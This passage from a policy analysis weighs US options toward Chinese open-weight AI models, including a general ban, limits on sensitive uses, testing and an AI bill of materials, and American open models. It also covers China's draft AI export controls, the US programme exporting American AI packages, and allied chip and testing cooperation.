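The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. The chairmen are right that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because anyone can modify and rename it. But a model is usually easier to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, whereas removing Huawei's equipment took years. Beijing also can't switch off a model that an American company has downloaded, although the company could lose access to newer versions.

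### Four options for Washington

Companies in the United States may legally use Chinese models, though some government departments ban them, according to a CNBC report excerpted on Slashdot. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of government systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They did not propose a general ban. DeepSeek's technology is already excluded from federal civilian agencies. The chairmen's 12 recommendations also include systematic testing, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and a programme to develop American open-weight models, according to Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

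The ratings below are illustrative.

| Option | Cost | Security gained | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban | High for startups and for defenders who need cheap tools | Less hidden behaviour in American products, but no protection from attackers | Poor |
| Ban in government and sensitive uses | Moderate, mostly for contractors | High, because hidden behaviour would do most harm there | Fairly good, through contracts and audits |
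| Testing and a bill of materials | Low to moderate | Moderate, because tests can miss hidden behaviour | Good for tests, weaker for suppliers' records |
| American open-weight models | High for whoever pays for training | Moderate, and greater as companies switch | None needed |

A general ban on Chinese models would cost large companies less than they might claim. Airbnb's two systems perform about 120 million tasks a year. If an American model cost one cent more per task, Airbnb would pay an extra $1.2 million a year, or $12 million at ten cents more, and it could afford either. But a startup that had built its main product on a Chinese model might not survive the change. The ban would also be very hard to enforce, since even a prominent company like Anysphere could release a product without customers knowing it contained a Chinese model.

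Limits on government and sensitive uses offer more security for the money. Agencies can write them into contracts and refuse to pay suppliers who break them. But a contractor could break them unknowingly, for example by writing federal software with a coding tool built on Kimi, so these limits depend on the bill of materials. The proposed limit on grants also needs an exception, because a DeepSeek model might be the cheapest way for a town's water company to find flaws, and the company could run it safely on a computer cut off from its control systems.

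Open-weight models are easy to test because the government can download them without the developer's cooperation. CAISI could test each major Chinese model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It could not test every modified version, given that DoorDash alone uses 25 model families. Nor can any test prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. Companies should therefore be allowed to use a model that passes for customer service, but not to control a power station.

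Companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, and American open-weight models would give them a cheap alternative. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to save money up front. If he is right, warnings will achieve little without such an alternative. As long as Chinese models are about six months behind, an American developer could match them by publishing a six-month-old model, which would teach Chinese developers fairly little. At parity, matching the best Chinese open model would mean giving away something close to the best American one. Washington would do better to pay for American open models now, and to aim them at ordinary business tasks, with their hacking capabilities reduced before release.

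The United States would do well to limit sensitive uses of Chinese models and back American open models, with testing to support both. A general ban would cost a lot and add little security. The chairmen seemed to accept much of this in July. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, they wrote to DoorDash that federal policy should apply "appropriately tailored safeguards" in high-risk uses while strengthening American alternatives.

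### Whether Chinese models will stay open

China could make some of these decisions for the United States. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of advanced models. Until the final list takes effect, Chinese companies must register any export of these technologies in advance.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds three thresholds in the draft and thinks that a model is covered if it meets any of them:

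- Its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train it. No released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) interprets the draft more narrowly, reporting that the limits on size and ranking apply to models trained on "important data". China's internet regulator defines this as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Under this interpretation, many large models might be exempt.

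The commerce ministry says it wants to encourage open-source development. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exporters would get licences automatically once they registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The rules may therefore change little for now, and ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

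The licensing rules will matter more as models grow. Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the licensing threshold, and a government that grants licences automatically this year can start refusing them next year. Parity would also weaken the commercial reason for releasing open weights. ChinaTalk describes open weights as a way for Chinese companies that were behind to win trust and users at the cost of revenue. A company with one of the best models in the world would have more to lose by giving it away. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest model, and the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China report that some new Chinese model licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

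The chance that Chinese labs will stop releasing open weights gives American companies a better reason to prepare replacements than the Huawei comparison does. A business can keep using the Qwen model it downloaded this year, but in two years it may have to pay Alibaba for a successor, or find that it can't get one. If Chinese labs released fewer open models, Washington would have less of a problem with Chinese weights in American products, but it would find Chinese capabilities harder to test.

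### Selling American AI abroad

The Trump administration's main answer to Chinese competition abroad is a programme to export complete packages of American AI. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia, each offering chips, data systems, models, security and applications for particular industries. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the summer, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Only 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia, which receive government help rather than a contract, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. This help includes faster decisions on export licences, introductions to foreign governments and priority access to federal finance, according to IT之家's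 *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*.

Many foreign buyers don't want a complete package. A ministry with its own data centre may need only a model that works well in the local language. Commerce seems to have recognised this. Since 30 November, it has let companies form a group around a particular deal and supply only the parts the buyer needs.

Selling the hardware does not guarantee that customers will use American models. A country could fill a new data centre with Nvidia chips and run Chinese models such as Qwen on them, and Z.ai already offers its models through Amazon's cloud. Washington might count this as an export success, and would be partly right because the United States would still supply the compute, but it would not have gained users for American models.

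Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, and Beijing's draft rules promise automatic licences for computing centres that Chinese companies build and operate overseas. But the chips Huawei offers for data centres abroad are scarce, and customers at home want them too. Huawei can probably win some politically important contracts at a low price, but it can't supply most of the world for the next few years. American companies are therefore strongest in data centres and weakest in cheap models.

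Other countries want low prices and assurance that nobody will cut them off. Shivam reports that China's draft rules have left Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Alibaba models uncertain about future releases and commercial use. An American package carries a similar risk, because Washington could refuse a licence for replacement chips or order a company to stop a service. The House chairmen fear that American firms will come to depend on Beijing, and a minister in Delhi or Brasília could fear dependence on Washington for similar reasons. The United States could reassure buyers by guaranteeing supplies and updates for a fixed number of years and by including open-weight models that would keep working even if relations with Washington broke down. At parity, such guarantees might win more customers than a slightly higher test score.

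### What allies would have to supply

Allies' most valuable contribution could be control over chipmaking. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that Chinese factories need, and South Korean companies lead in the fast memory used in AI chips. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan American export-control bill, would need the support of the European Union, Japan and South Korea to work, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*. Because Chinese chip production could affect the balance of compute in 2030 about as much as American policy, a plan for parity that left out these countries would have a serious gap.

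Allies could also share the work of testing. The British institute, which is better funded than CAISI, has already tested Kimi K3 with it. If Japan, South Korea and the EU joined them, each could test in its own languages and on its own industrial systems, and a warning from several governments would be harder to dismiss as American protectionism. In September 2026, American security agencies also called for allied nations to share information about distillation, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Without shared information, a Chinese developer blocked in one country could send its questions through accounts in another.

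Joint purchasing would help most with open-weight models, because training is expensive but developers pay for it once, and each extra copy is almost free. If training a good open model and keeping it up to date cost $1 billion, ten governments could pay $100 million each and use the model in all their hospitals and tax offices. They would have to agree on what it should do, and some would want their own companies to build it. A common bill of materials would be an easier first step, since suppliers could then keep one set of records for every country.

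Allies have good reasons to be wary. The tariffs Trump announced in April 2025 applied to friendly countries as well as China, so Washington was making its friends' exports to the United States more expensive while asking them to give up sales to Chinese customers. The United States is also offering China Nvidia's H200 chips, which makes it hard to ask the Netherlands to give up ASML's sales to China.

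The chip rules have been unpredictable too. Commerce formally revoked the Biden administration's unenforced worldwide limits only in November 2026. It imposed the new licence requirements, which exempt American companies, on Malaysia and four other countries the same day it named its 33 export consortia. A Malaysian data-centre company may therefore have to wait for a licence while an American competitor nearby does not.

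The new rule closes loopholes, but a government deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on American equipment has to consider what the rules will be in five years. Washington could give trusted buyers a fixed licence period and promise notice before any change, with an exception for proven smuggling. It could also exempt countries from tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment if they adopted matching controls on China. Washington would give up some revenue and some freedom to change policy quickly, but allies would then have a reason to limit their own sales and to keep the limits in place after Chinese models had caught up.
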